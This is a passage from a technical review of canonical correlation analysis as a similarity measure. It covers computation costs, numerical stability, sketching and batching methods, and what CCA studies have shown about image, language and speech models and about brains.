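For mean CCA the p³ terms cancel, leaving 10np² operations, compared with 4np² for linear CKA. At a trillion operations per second, every score in the table would take less than two seconds. PWCCA takes more operations because it needs the canonical variables as well as the correlations. A full singular value decomposition takes roughly 20p³ operations, or 1.4 trillion here.

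Memory is not a problem at this size. In single precision (four bytes per number), each representation takes 164 MB and each p × p matrix takes 67 MB.

Linear CKA gives the same result from the n × n tables of dot products between examples. Building both tables takes 2n²p operations, which is fewer than 4np² when n is less than 2p. The tables are wasteful when there are many examples and few features. Armenta used full tables for 25,000 images, although the layers had only 1,024 or 2,048 features. Each table holds 625 million numbers, or 2.5 GB in single precision, while the largest matrix of feature products would take up 17 MB. Armenta's debiased version of CKA doesn't require the full tables, because a program can calculate their diagonals and row sums directly from the features.

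### Very wide layers

Convolutional layers are much more demanding. A layer with 64 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 features if we count every channel at every position. Its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 GB in single precision. Comparing two such layers requires two covariance matrices and a matrix of cross products, which together take up 52 GB.

With 10,000 images the calculation would also be pointless, because every canonical correlation would be 1. Keeping the null baseline of mean squared CCA near 0.05 takes twenty examples per feature, or 1.3 million images. Each representation then takes up 344 GB, and mean CCA takes about 56,000 trillion operations, or more than 15 hours at a trillion operations per second. At the same speed, linear CKA on 10,000 images takes 13 seconds and uses tables of 400 MB each. Linear CKA on 1.3 million images would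 take more than six hours, so most of the difference comes from the number of examples CCA needs. The whitening and singular values account for only a factor of 2.5.

Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each position in each image as a row and each channel as a column. For m images of height h and width w with c channels, they give the running time of Procrustes distance as

- O(mh²w²c² + h³w³c³) with every position and channel as a separate feature
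- O(mhwc² + c³) with channels as the only features.

O notation describes how the time grows and leaves out constant factors. In the example, the first term shrinks by a factor of hw = 1,024, and the covariance matrix shrinks from 17 GB to 16 kB. The same rearrangement works for CCA.

Using the same mixture of channels at every position changes the comparison. A signal in the top left of one network's layer can no longer match a signal in the bottom right of the other's. Williams and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a score that ignores position treats an image and a scrambled version of it as equivalent. They also tried shifting one layer relative to the other to improve the match. The search took a lot of computation and the best shifts were usually close to zero, so they suggest leaving it out.

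### Whitening once per network

Whitening X does not involve Y, so a study can whiten each network once and reuse the result in every comparison. A study of 100 networks has 4,950 pairs but needs only 100 whitenings. The table gives the number of operations in trillions, again with 10,000 examples and 4,096 features.

| Score | Work done once per network | Work done for each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
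| Mean CCA, whitening repeated for every pair | – | 8,305 | 8,305 |
| Mean CCA | 58 | 2,568 | 2,626 |
| Procrustes distance | – | 2,568 | 2,568 |
| Mean squared CCA | 58 | 1,661 | 1,719 |
| Linear CKA | 17 | 1,661 | 1,678 |
| Mean squared CCA, from n × n tables | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Linear CKA, from n × n tables | 41 | 1 | 42 |

When each network's whitening is reused across pairs, mean squared CCA takes only 2% more computation than linear CKA, and mean CCA only 2% more than Procrustes distance. At ten trillion operations per second, whitening adds about six seconds to a job of nearly three minutes. Its share of the work shrinks as the number of networks grows. For the 2,000 networks that Williams and colleagues compared, which form about two million pairs, whitening would be a fraction of a percent of the work.

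The last two rows use the tables of dot products between examples. For whitened data, a program can likewise build the table Q_XQ_Xᵀ once for each network, then compare two networks by multiplying their tables entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes 0.2 billion operations per pair instead of 336 billion, but the tables for 100 networks fill 40 GB, compared with 16 GB for the whitened representations. The method doesn't work for mean CCA or Procrustes distance, which need the singular values themselves, not just the sum of their squares.

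Shuffling the examples to estimate a null baseline doesn't require whitening again. Reordering the rows of X leaves XᵀX unchanged, so the program only has to reorder the rows of Q_X. With 200 shuffles for each of the 4,950 pairs, mean squared CCA takes about 332,000 trillion operations, of which whitening is less than 0.02%. Mean CCA takes about 514,000 trillion because the program must compute new singular values for every shuffle. With n × n tables, mean squared CCA takes only about 300 trillion operations, although reading the tables from memory would probably take longer than the arithmetic.

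### Rounding and faint directions

Evaluating the formula Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) as written, by computing XᵀX first, can lose directions with small singular values to rounding. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, and forming XᵀX squares it. In the worked example, Y = [10u, 0.1x₂] has a condition number of 100, and YᵀY has a condition number of 10,000.

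A pair of nearly identical features shows the damage. Let a and b be uncorrelated signals of length 1, and let Y = [a, a + 0.0001b]. Then

YᵀY = [1, 1; 1, 1.00000001].

Single precision keeps about seven digits, so the last entry rounds to 1. All four entries are now equal, so the matrix has no inverse and no longer contains any information about b. Y itself still contains b to about three digits, and a QR factorization, which works on Y directly, recovers b to roughly that accuracy.

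Björck and Golub's 1973 method avoids forming XᵀX. *Efficient Dimensionality Reduction for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Avron, Toledo and colleagues, 2012) describes the method as computing the whitened columns directly from a QR factorization or a singular value decomposition of each representation.

QR is safer but takes about 60% more operations than whitening through XᵀX with a Cholesky factorization, which writes XᵀX as RᵀR. In the example with 4,096 features, QR takes 0.58 trillion operations and Cholesky takes 0.36 trillion. Forming XᵀX in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, reduces the Cholesky method's loss to directions weaker than about one part in 100 million relative to the strongest, but every matrix then takes twice as much memory.

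Kornblith and colleagues point out that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when the condition number is large. Many language models run in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three digits or fewer, so rounding would erase b before anyone saved the activations. No algorithm could then recover b, and whitening would amplify the rounding errors to unit variance.

A ridge penalty limits this amplification. *Sharper Bounds for Regularized Data Fitting* (2016) replaces the ordinary factorization with X = QR, where RᵀR = XᵀX + λI and λ is the penalty. The regularized canonical correlations are still the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, but the columns of Q no longer have length 1. A program can compute R stably, without forming XᵀX, by appending √λ times the identity matrix to the bottom of X and factorizing the taller matrix.

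### Truncation and random sketching

If a study keeps only 100 principal components of each representation, the product for each pair takes 0.2 billion operations instead of 336 billion. The overall saving depends on how the program finds the components. A full decomposition of X takes more operations than the QR factorization it replaces. Randomized methods find only the leading components by multiplying X by about 100 random vectors a few times, at 8 billion operations each time. They suit a fixed number of components better than SVCCA's 99% threshold, because the number needed to reach a threshold isn't known in advance.

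Nonlinear versions of CCA depend much more on truncation. Kernel CCA replaces the features with a table of nonlinear similarities between n examples, and decomposing that table directly takes time of order n³. Karakasis and Saad describe a method that keeps only m dimensions of the table, which reduces the time to order m²n and the memory to order mn. With 10,000 examples and m = 100, the time falls by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

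Random sketching reduces the number of rows instead. The simplest version picks examples at random, but this fails if an important signal is active on only a few of them. Avron and colleagues first flip the signs of random rows and then mix all the rows with a fast transform related to the Fourier transform. This spreads every signal across all the rows without changing the canonical correlations, because the mixing is a rotation of the space of examples. A random selection of the mixed rows then gives approximate canonical correlations.

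Avron and colleagues tested the method against Björck and Golub's on a laptop:

| Data | Size | Exact method | Sketching | Largest error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy mixtures of the same signals | 120,000 rows, 60 features each | 2.04 s | 0.92 s | 0.011 |
| Noise and a matrix containing some of it | 80,000 rows, 80 and 60 features | – | about 40% less time | 0.02 |
| Video frames and their labels | 43,907 rows, 120 and 101 features | 2.03 s | 0.69 s | 0.055 |

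The method estimated the largest correlations most accurately. Its estimates of small ones could be off by as much as the correlations themselves, and in two of the three tests it tended to overestimate. Mean CCA may average hundreds of small correlations, and errors in the same direction don't cancel. Avron and colleagues also prove that this kind of sketch must retain nearly all the rows to keep every error small relative to the correlation itself.

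Sketching also needs tables with far more rows than columns. With the first test's settings, the sample-size formula gives about 27,000 of the 120,000 rows. For two layers of 4,096 features, the same formula gives about 1.7 million rows, so sketching would save nothing in a study with 10,000 or even a million examples.

### Working in batches

Stochastic algorithms process a small batch of examples at a time, so the full data never have to fit in memory. Whitening makes this difficult, and *Finding Linear Structure in Large Datasets with Scalable Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2015) cites it as the reason these algorithms came later for CCA than for principal component analysis. The covariance matrix of a batch is correct on average, but its inverse is not, so averaging results over whitened batches gives a biased answer.

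Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023), in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA*, get around this with an objective that contains no inverse. Let C be the covariance between the two sets of learned signals, counted in both directions, and V the sum of the covariances within each set. Their method minimizes

−2 tr(C) + ‖V‖².

The first term of the objective favors learned signals that vary together, while the second keeps them from growing without limit and discourages duplicates. Two independent batches give unbiased estimates of both terms. The objective has no false minima in which a local search could get stuck, and at its minimum the learned signals span the same subspace as the leading canonical variables.

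After one pass through a video dataset, this method captured more of the total correlation than two earlier stochastic methods at every batch size from 5 to 100. In a related test with neural networks and 50 learned dimensions, a method that applied the ordinary CCA objective to each batch failed when the batches had fewer than 50 examples.

The savings are largest when a researcher wants only a few canonical correlations. Each step takes time of order MKD, for a batch of M examples, K learned dimensions and D features in total. With K = 10 and two layers of 4,096 features each, a pass through the data takes little computation. A similarity score that averages all 4,096 correlations needs K = 4,096, and then even one pass takes as many operations as the exact calculation, to within a constant factor. Chapman and colleagues also analyzed 582,565 genetic variants and 82 brain measurements from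 33,333 people on a standard laptop, but they used partial least squares, which is the limit of CCA under a maximal ridge penalty and involves no whitening.

Streaming methods differ in how much memory they need. *Stochastic Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2017) describes one whose memory use grows linearly with the number of features, given a good estimate of the leading canonical correlation. *Sliding Window Informative Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that another, Gen-Oja, needs memory and time per update that grow with the square of the number of features if implemented exactly as published.

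At moderate widths, a simpler solution is to add up XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY batch by batch, since each is a sum over examples, and whiten once at the end. For two layers of 4,096 features, the three matrices take up 201 MB however many examples there are, and the answer is exact apart from rounding. Updating a QR factorization batch by batch instead also avoids squaring the condition number.

Linear CKA is easier to split into batches. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith compared every layer of large image networks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), and found it hard to hold all the activations in memory. So they computed debiased versions of the three terms in CKA on batches of 256 images, averaged each term over ten passes through the test set, and then combined the averages. They prove that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset. With 10,000 examples and 4,096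 features, ten passes take about 0.21 trillion operations, less than a third of the full calculation, and the largest table has 256 rows.

The batch size seems to matter little in practice. *Objectives Matter* (2023) found no noticeable differences between batches of 32 and 1,024 examples, or between totals of 1,000 and a million examples, and used batches of 32 and a total of 1,024. Such small batches would not work for CCA, because any batch with fewer examples than features gives canonical correlations of 1.

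### Measured running times

Factorizations take longer in practice than their operation counts suggest. In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues recorded the average time for each comparison, in seconds:

| Model | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Linear regression | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2 (language) | 0.42 | 2.2 | 14.4 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
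| ViT-L/32 (vision) | 0.74 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 (vision) | 5.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-101 (vision) | 110 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 23.0 | 26.4 |

PWCCA took 47 times as long as linear CKA on SmolLM2. Part of the gap comes from the full singular value decomposition that PWCCA needs. The gap probably also arises because processors run large matrix products at close to full speed, while factorizations involve many smaller steps that must run one after another. SVCCA was not reliably faster than PWCCA, perhaps because the program computed a full decomposition before discarding components.

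On the two ResNets the order reversed, and linear CKA was the slowest of the five. Klabunde and colleagues note that the computation needed for methods based on tables between examples generally grows with the square of the number of inputs. If their program built such tables for CKA even when examples greatly outnumbered features, this would explain the reversal. The times come from different machines and from datasets of different sizes, so the researchers offer them only as broad estimates. Still, the times show that the implementation can affect running time more than the choice of score does.

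*Canonical Correlation Neural Networks* (2026) also points to the factorization as the slow step. On synthetic data, CCA was slower than two kinds of neural network that use covariance matrices without decomposing them, for most of the widths tested. Deep CCA, which trains networks to produce correlated signals, was faster still because it decomposes only a small matrix of learned features. These networks solve different problems from CCA, so they don't replace it as a similarity score.

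In most studies of language models, running the models takes more computation than whitening their activity. A model with 7 billion parameters, which typically has a width of 4,096, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 trillion for 10,000 tokens. Whitening one layer adds 0.4% to that, and whitening all 32 layers adds 13%. Comparing every layer of one such model with every layer of another takes 344 trillion operations for the matrix products, which linear CKA also needs if it works from the features. Mean CCA also requires singular values for every pair, which add another 188 trillion operations, while mean squared CCA does not. For large grids of layers, the choice between these two measures therefore affects the amount of computation more than the decision to whiten. Whitening becomes an obstacle when a layer has tens of thousands of features, but at that width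 finding enough examples is usually the harder problem.

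## What canonical correlation has shown about neural networks

Most CCA findings about neural networks come from SVCCA and PWCCA, the variants that reduce the influence of low-variance directions. The findings range from the order in which layers converge during training to similarities between large language models. Their reliability varies a lot, partly because some studies used many examples per feature and others very few.

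### Early studies of image networks

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network (which adds each block's input to its output) to classify CIFAR-10 images. At several points during training, they used SVCCA to compare every layer with every layer of the finished network. Apart from the very top layers, the layers nearest the input reached their final representations first.

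They turned this finding into a method called Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer at a point in training proportional to the layer's depth. In a ten-layer network, layer 3 would stop changing after 30% of training. Frozen layers need no further gradient calculations, and the method also improved accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs.

Part of the bottom-up pattern could arise without any learning. A 3 × 3 filter on a color image takes 27 numbers as input. With 27 or more such filters, a layer's outputs before the nonlinearity span every weighted sum of those numbers, for almost any choice of weights. Full CCA would therefore give a score of 1 between the untrained layer and the trained one. The match is not exact after the nonlinearity, but the lowest layers still start out closer to their trained state than higher layers do. Freeze Training is better evidence that the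 lowest layers settle early, because freezing a layer that still needed much training should reduce accuracy.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions that two networks share are important for accuracy. They took a layer of 512 units in two networks with different random starting weights and ranked the directions that SVCCA matched between them. Restricting the layer's output to the top 25 directions gave almost the same accuracy as using all 512, without retraining. Reaching that accuracy with random units or the most active units took far more of them. The matched directions were also spread over many units, since even 100 well-chosen units could not preserve the accuracy of the top 20 directions.

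Chance matches are not a serious concern for a layer of this size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 100 per unit, and even its 10,000 test images provide about 20 per unit. The experiment is also more informative than a similarity score alone, because it shows how changing the layer's activity affects the output.

### Generalizing, memorizing and wide networks

A network can learn random labels for its training images, but only by memorizing them. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and five on one fixed set of random labels, then compared the networks in pairs with PWCCA. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. Although the memorizing networks had all learned the same random labels, they were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained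 on correct labels.

The researchers averaged each channel over all positions in the image, so the widest layers had 512 features for 50,000 images. The null baseline of mean squared CCA is then only about 0.01. Unweighted CCA gave the same broad result but did not show the generalizing networks becoming more similar in the last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations did not reveal the difference between the groups. This would be expected if the networks had learned similar signals in different coordinates.

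In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. Morcos and colleagues suggest that any image classifier needs similar early detectors, such as those for edges. But their first layer had 64 filters of size 3 × 3, so the argument about 27 inputs also applies, and CCA would give a high score even if the filters were quite different. Davari and colleagues found a related weakness in linear CKA.

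Another experiment varied the networks from 0.25 to 7 times the standard width. Wider networks were more similar to each other, even though the comparison used only 128 randomly chosen filters from each final layer. Kornblith and colleagues later found the same result with linear CKA, so the trend does not depend on CCA's invariance.

Test accuracy correlated at −0.96 with the PWCCA distance between networks. Morcos and colleagues suggest that this distance might predict test accuracy without a separate set of test images. However, width alone could explain the correlation, because wider networks are both more accurate and more similar to other networks of their size. Their third experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the distance predicts accuracy. Among 200 networks of identical design, PWCCA found five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, but many networks in different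 clusters had similar test accuracy. The clusters reflect a real difference between the networks, since they almost exactly matched groups that earlier work had found by deleting filters and measuring the loss of accuracy.

### Language models during training and across languages

Morcos and colleagues also examined LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. When trained on two standard collections of text, these models showed the same bottom-up pattern as image networks. The pattern also appeared with cosine and Euclidean distances, though less clearly. In a deeper model, unweighted mean CCA gave noticeably different results from PWCCA, so the result there depends on how heavily the low-variance directions are weighted.

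Many canonical correlations kept changing long after the models had stopped improving. To find out which directions mattered, the researchers compared an early point in training with the midpoint and picked the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. The first group remained stable for the rest of training, while the second kept changing. This was the main evidence for weighting the correlations instead of taking a plain average.

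Researchers disagree about whether the multilingual model mBERT represents all its languages in a common space. mBERT learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages and often performs well in languages for which it had no task-specific training. Singh and colleagues (2019) compared translated sentences with CCA and concluded that mBERT gives each language its own part of the representation space. Other researchers found a space common to all languages. Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022), who describe the disagreement in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, point out that the choice of similarity measure can affect the answer.

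CCA is poorly suited to testing whether two languages share a space in a model, because it ignores where in the space the information lies. Suppose a model stores English sentences in one half of its dimensions and French sentences in the other half, with the same information about each sentence. The languages then have separate subspaces, but every canonical correlation between a set of sentences and its translations is 1. A low score would show that the linearly readable information differs between the languages, but not whether they share a space.

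Foroutan and colleagues therefore looked at the model's weights, removing half of them for each language and task and keeping those that the task needed most. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the reduced networks found with English or French also worked for every other language tested. When the task was to fill in missing words, no reduced network transferred fully to another language, so how much the languages share seems to depend on the task.

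### Speech models and known quantities

CCA can also compare a layer with something the researcher already understands. For a speech model, one table can hold the layer's activity, with one row per spoken word. The other has a column for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the speaker said that word and a 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of these columns assigns each word a fixed number, so each squared canonical correlation is the share of variance along one direction of the layer that comes from differences between word averages rather than between recordings of the same word.

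*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) used PWCCA to compare the layers of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabeled recordings, with acoustic measurements and with word vectors that capture pronunciation or meaning. The PWCCA score depends on which of the two tables supplies the weights, so the researchers computed it both ways and averaged the results. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) added comparisons with word identity (500 words) and part of speech (45 categories). *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) made similar comparisons for models that process speech at several time scales.

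In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) compared these scores with performance on speech recognition and language understanding. The scores reliably indicated which layers would be useful for these tasks, and using a single layer often worked as well as using all of them, or better.

Pasad and colleagues also found that the pattern across layers varied with the model's training objective. In wav2vec 2.0, for instance, information about phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and words declines in the last layers, but not in HuBERT, a similar model. Both models learn to predict labels for hidden stretches of sound, but they differ in more than their objective. The wav2vec 2.0 model picks the right label from a small set of alternatives and learns the labels as it trains. HuBERT chooses among all labels, which come from grouping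 similar sounds. After one round of training, a new HuBERT model starts from scratch with labels based on the previous model's activity.

In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated these differences by training HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's objective. The number of training rounds had a much larger effect on the PWCCA scores than the objective did. With either objective, the score for word identity peaked at about 0.60 in the first round and 0.66 in the second, and it fell much less in the final layers after the second round. Information about the speaker's identity declined instead. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as two rounds of HuBERT still resembled the first-round models, so longer training does not explain the result.

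The first-round models reproduced the pattern of wav2vec 2.0, which supports the earlier measurements, but the earlier explanation of that pattern did not hold up. A CCA score can show that two models differ without identifying which design choice is responsible. Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to models of this type and to the smaller of the available sizes.

Their sample would have been small for ordinary CCA. They used at most 7,500 spoken words for layers with 768 features, and at that size unrelated data would have a mean squared CCA of about 0.10. They reduced this problem by penalizing the fit, cross-validating it and averaging nine fits from three samples of the data. They also included an untrained network, which, unlike shuffled labels, shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the sound itself.

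### Sparse-autoencoder features in different models

Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rewriting the model's activity x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction and fⱼ is its strength for the current token. The sum has thousands of terms, but training keeps nearly all of the strengths at zero for any given token. Each term is an SAE feature, and many of them respond to one recognizable concept, such as the names of months.

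Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether different models arrange these features in similar ways. They ran the same text through two models, paired each SAE feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated best with it, and compared the directions dⱼ. Their tables have one row per matched pair of SAE features, not one per input, and the columns are the coordinates of each model's activity. SVCCA on these tables tests whether one linear map can take the directions in one model to their partners in the other.

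The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. For later layers of two Llama models, it was 0.30. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two Gemma models and found a peak of 0.73 in the middle layers, about 0.35 in the early layers, and at most 0.034 for random pairings. This confirms that the calculation is repeatable, but it adds little evidence that the result is general, because it used the same models and nearly the same method.

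The Gemma SAEs have 16,384 features each, and Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the pairs after filtering, which leaves matrices of roughly 3,300 rows, with 2,304 columns for one model and 3,584 for the other. With so few rows, full CCA would give a score of 1 for any pairing, even a random one. Because the random scores were near zero, the calculation must have discarded almost all of the dimensions before comparing the models, so the score measures similarity only in the few that remained.

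The random scores also suggest how many dimensions remained. If a comparison involves one direction per model, the absolute correlation between two unrelated directions measured on n pairs averages about 0.8/√(n − 1). The table compares this value with the published scores for groups of related SAE features in two small Pythia models.

| Group | Pairs of SAE features | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs | 0.8/√(n − 1) |
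|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The agreement is close. With two canonical correlations instead of one, the random scores would be about 0.08 for the 228 pairs and 0.24 for the 24 pairs. Lan and colleagues describe their score as a mean of the top canonical correlations, but judging from their numbers, the published scores probably reflect a single direction in each model. The matched scores are far above chance, so the models share that direction, but the scores are weak evidence that the feature spaces are similar as a whole.

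Other results fit this reading. RSA, which uses the distances between all the SAE features, gave a score of only 0.195 where SVCCA gave 0.70, and Son and colleagues found a maximum of 0.22. RSA is more sensitive to linear distortions, which could explain part of this gap. SVCCA was also erratic. Lan and colleagues mention that pairs with an average activity correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

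The scores also describe only the minority of SAE features that match best, because Lan and colleagues removed features that respond mainly to things like punctuation and kept only pairs with at least one strongly activating word in common. When they trained their own SAEs on far less text, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filters, so how much the models appear to share depends on the SAEs as well as on the models.

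*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. A feature that appears in one language model's SAE but not in another's is therefore weak evidence that the two models represent different concepts.

### Comparing activity in large language models

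Studies that apply CCA directly to activity are easier to interpret. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) compared text-embedding models with each other and instruction-tuned language models with each other, using 64 or 128 principal components, 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Even with 128 components, the null baseline for mean squared CCA is only about 0.01 on the training set and 0.06 on the test set. The embedding models' SVCCA scores were consistently high across several datasets, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation. However, the result covers only the leading components.

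*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used CCA to compare each vision-language model with itself under different image conditions. For each word, it recorded the model's final-layer activity with no image, a blank image, random noise or a matching photograph, then compared the conditions using ten principal components. With 500 words, for instance, ten components would give a baseline of 0.02. Before selecting the components, the researchers scaled every column to equal variance, so rotating the model's coordinates could change which components they kept.

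*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compared selected groups of neurons across pairs of language models and repeated the analysis with random neurons. This control can show whether the selected neurons are more alike than others, but not whether either score is above chance, because the activity of random neurons may also be related across models. The main reported value is the first canonical correlation, which small samples inflate more than the other canonical correlations, so a shuffled control would be especially useful.

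*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used shuffling. It searched for signals present in many layers of one model with generalized CCA, which extends CCA to more than two tables. The method builds a matrix for each layer that projects signals onto the layer's column span, then adds these matrices. In a 32-layer model, for example, a signal that lies in every layer's span has an eigenvalue of 32 in the sum.

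The researchers shuffled the examples separately in each layer to decide how many signals to keep. This test rules out chance, but the similarity could still have a simpler cause. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total from the earlier layers, so neighboring layers will share signals even if the later ones make little use of them.

### Mapping the connections inside a model

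CCA scores can also be used to link parts of a single model into a map. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such maps from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They gave a model 400 reasoning questions and averaged each head's activity over the answer. For every pair of heads, they ran CCA on the components that explained 99% of the variance, then linked the quarter of pairs with the highest scores.

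The resulting maps had more of a "small-world" structure in better models, with tight clusters and short paths between them. The small-world index is the product of two ratios: the map's clustering relative to that of randomly rewired maps, and its path efficiency relative to theirs. On the harder questions, the index rose from 0.46 early in the training of Pythia-6.9B to 1.19 at the end, while the model's prediction error fell. Across six Qwen and Llama models, it rose from 0.93 in the weakest to 1.70 in the strongest. These comparisons are only correlational, because the better models were also larger or had trained for longer.

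The way Huang and colleagues combined the canonical correlations is a bigger concern. Instead of averaging them, they transformed each one to emphasize high values and added up the results:

similarity = atanh(ρ₁) + atanh(ρ₂) + …

They acknowledge that the sum depends on how many components each head keeps. With 400 examples, the number of components can affect the sum more than any real relationship does. Suppose two heads keep 20 components each and all 20 canonical correlations are 0.9. Their similarity is 20 × 1.47 = 29. Two unrelated heads that keep 100 components each would have canonical correlations averaging about 0.44 by chance and a similarity of about 52, so the map would link them before the related pair.

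How often this happens depends on how much the number of components varies between heads. The randomly rewired maps do not test for it, because they start from links already selected by the method. Shuffling the questions separately for each head before calculating the similarities would show how much of the map comes from sample size and dimensionality. Huang and colleagues do not report this control.

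The maps were also tested as a guide to which parts of a model to prune. Heads with most of their links inside one cluster kept more of their weights. With 70% of the weights removed from Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was about 49 or 50, depending on the questions used to make the map, compared with 70.7 under a standard method. The maps therefore help identify where a model can lose weights.

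Most of that information seems to concern whole layers. In a test on Qwen3-8B, using the map only to divide the pruning between layers raised perplexity from 52.6 to 58.3, while using it only to choose between heads raised it to 97.6. The number of components that a layer's heads keep might guide the pruning almost as well as the links between them. Comparing the map with that simpler rule would show whether the canonical correlations add anything.

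### Shared information and shared mechanism

A high CCA score shows that two representations contain much of the same linearly readable information, but not that the networks compute that information in the same way or use it for the same purpose. For example, two language models might both represent whether a sentence contains a negation. One might use this signal to judge the sentence's sentiment, while the later layers of the other do not use it. The canonical correlation for the signal would still be 1.

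A low CCA score does not establish that two networks represent different information. Suppose one network represents a quantity v that is equally often positive and negative, and another represents v². The two can be uncorrelated even though v completely determines v². CCA would detect the relationship only if the first network also represented v² or the second also represented v.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that CCA does not identify matching concepts either. They distinguish translation, converting one model's activity into the other's through a set of concepts, from concept consistency, where the same input activates the same concepts in both models. If the maps between activity and concepts are linear, training for either goal gives the CCA solution. With sparse autoencoders, achieving one goal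 does not reliably achieve the other. A good linear map between two models can therefore exist without a one-to-one match between their concepts.

Interventions can test such a match more directly. Dhimoila and colleagues developed a benchmark that measures how well concepts and interventions transfer from one representation to another. To check it, they showed human judges images that strongly activated a concept in one representation and asked them to pick the matching set from the other. The judges' odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times as high for concepts that scored well on the benchmark as for concepts from models trained without alignment.

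CCA can supply candidate directions for such tests. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) uses the canonical directions to select and transform representations without further training the models. A researcher could likewise remove a shared direction from both networks and check whether the same behavior changes. Raghu and colleagues did something similar when they kept only 25 directions of a layer and measured what the network could still do.

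## What canonical correlation has shown about brains

An electrode array records perhaps a hundred of the millions of neurons in a brain area, and over weeks it loses some of them and gains others. Two recordings from one animal may therefore share few neurons, and recordings from different animals share none. *From monkeys to humans*, which transfers decoders of muscle activity between individuals, points out that a decoder built on one individual's firing rates therefore cannot work directly on another's.

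Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, explain why CCA suits the problem. They assume that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few patterns of joint activity that drive the whole population. Neuroscientists call the time course of these patterns latent dynamics. Recording different neurons changes the weights but not the patterns, and the change in weights does not affect CCA's result as long as both recordings contain all the patterns.

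### From spikes to canonical correlations

In studies of movement, each row of the representation matrix usually stands for a moment within a trial. Row 312 might be 100 milliseconds after the start of a reach to the upper-right target in both recordings. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the same time window from every trial and keep equally many trials for each target. Some researchers average the trials for a target, while others string single trials together.
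2. Count each neuron's spikes in short bins, often 30 milliseconds long, and smooth the counts over time.
3. Reduce each recording separately to about ten principal components.
4. Run CCA on the two ten-column matrices, and average either all the canonical correlations or only the top four.
5. Compare the result with a ceiling, such as the score between two sets of trials from one session, and with a control that should score low.

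This is SVCCA with a fixed number of components.

Chance matches are a smaller problem here than in wide network layers. With eight targets, 15 trials per target and 15 time bins per trial, there are 1,800 rows for ten columns. Smoothing makes neighboring rows alike, but even with 300 independent rows, mean squared CCA would have a null baseline of only 0.03. But the largest canonical correlation would typically be about a third by chance, so an average of the top four starts well above zero. A more serious concern is that all trials have the same sequence of events. If activity rises at the start of every movement in both animals, that rise will correlate regardless of what else their brains do.

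### A network that drives muscles

*A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* (Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues, 2015) compared monkey motor cortex with recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Two monkeys made 27 kinds of reach, some curving around barriers. The researchers recorded 161 neural units in one monkey and 307 in the other, and the activity of the main upper-arm muscles. They then trained networks of 300 units to reproduce the muscle activity.

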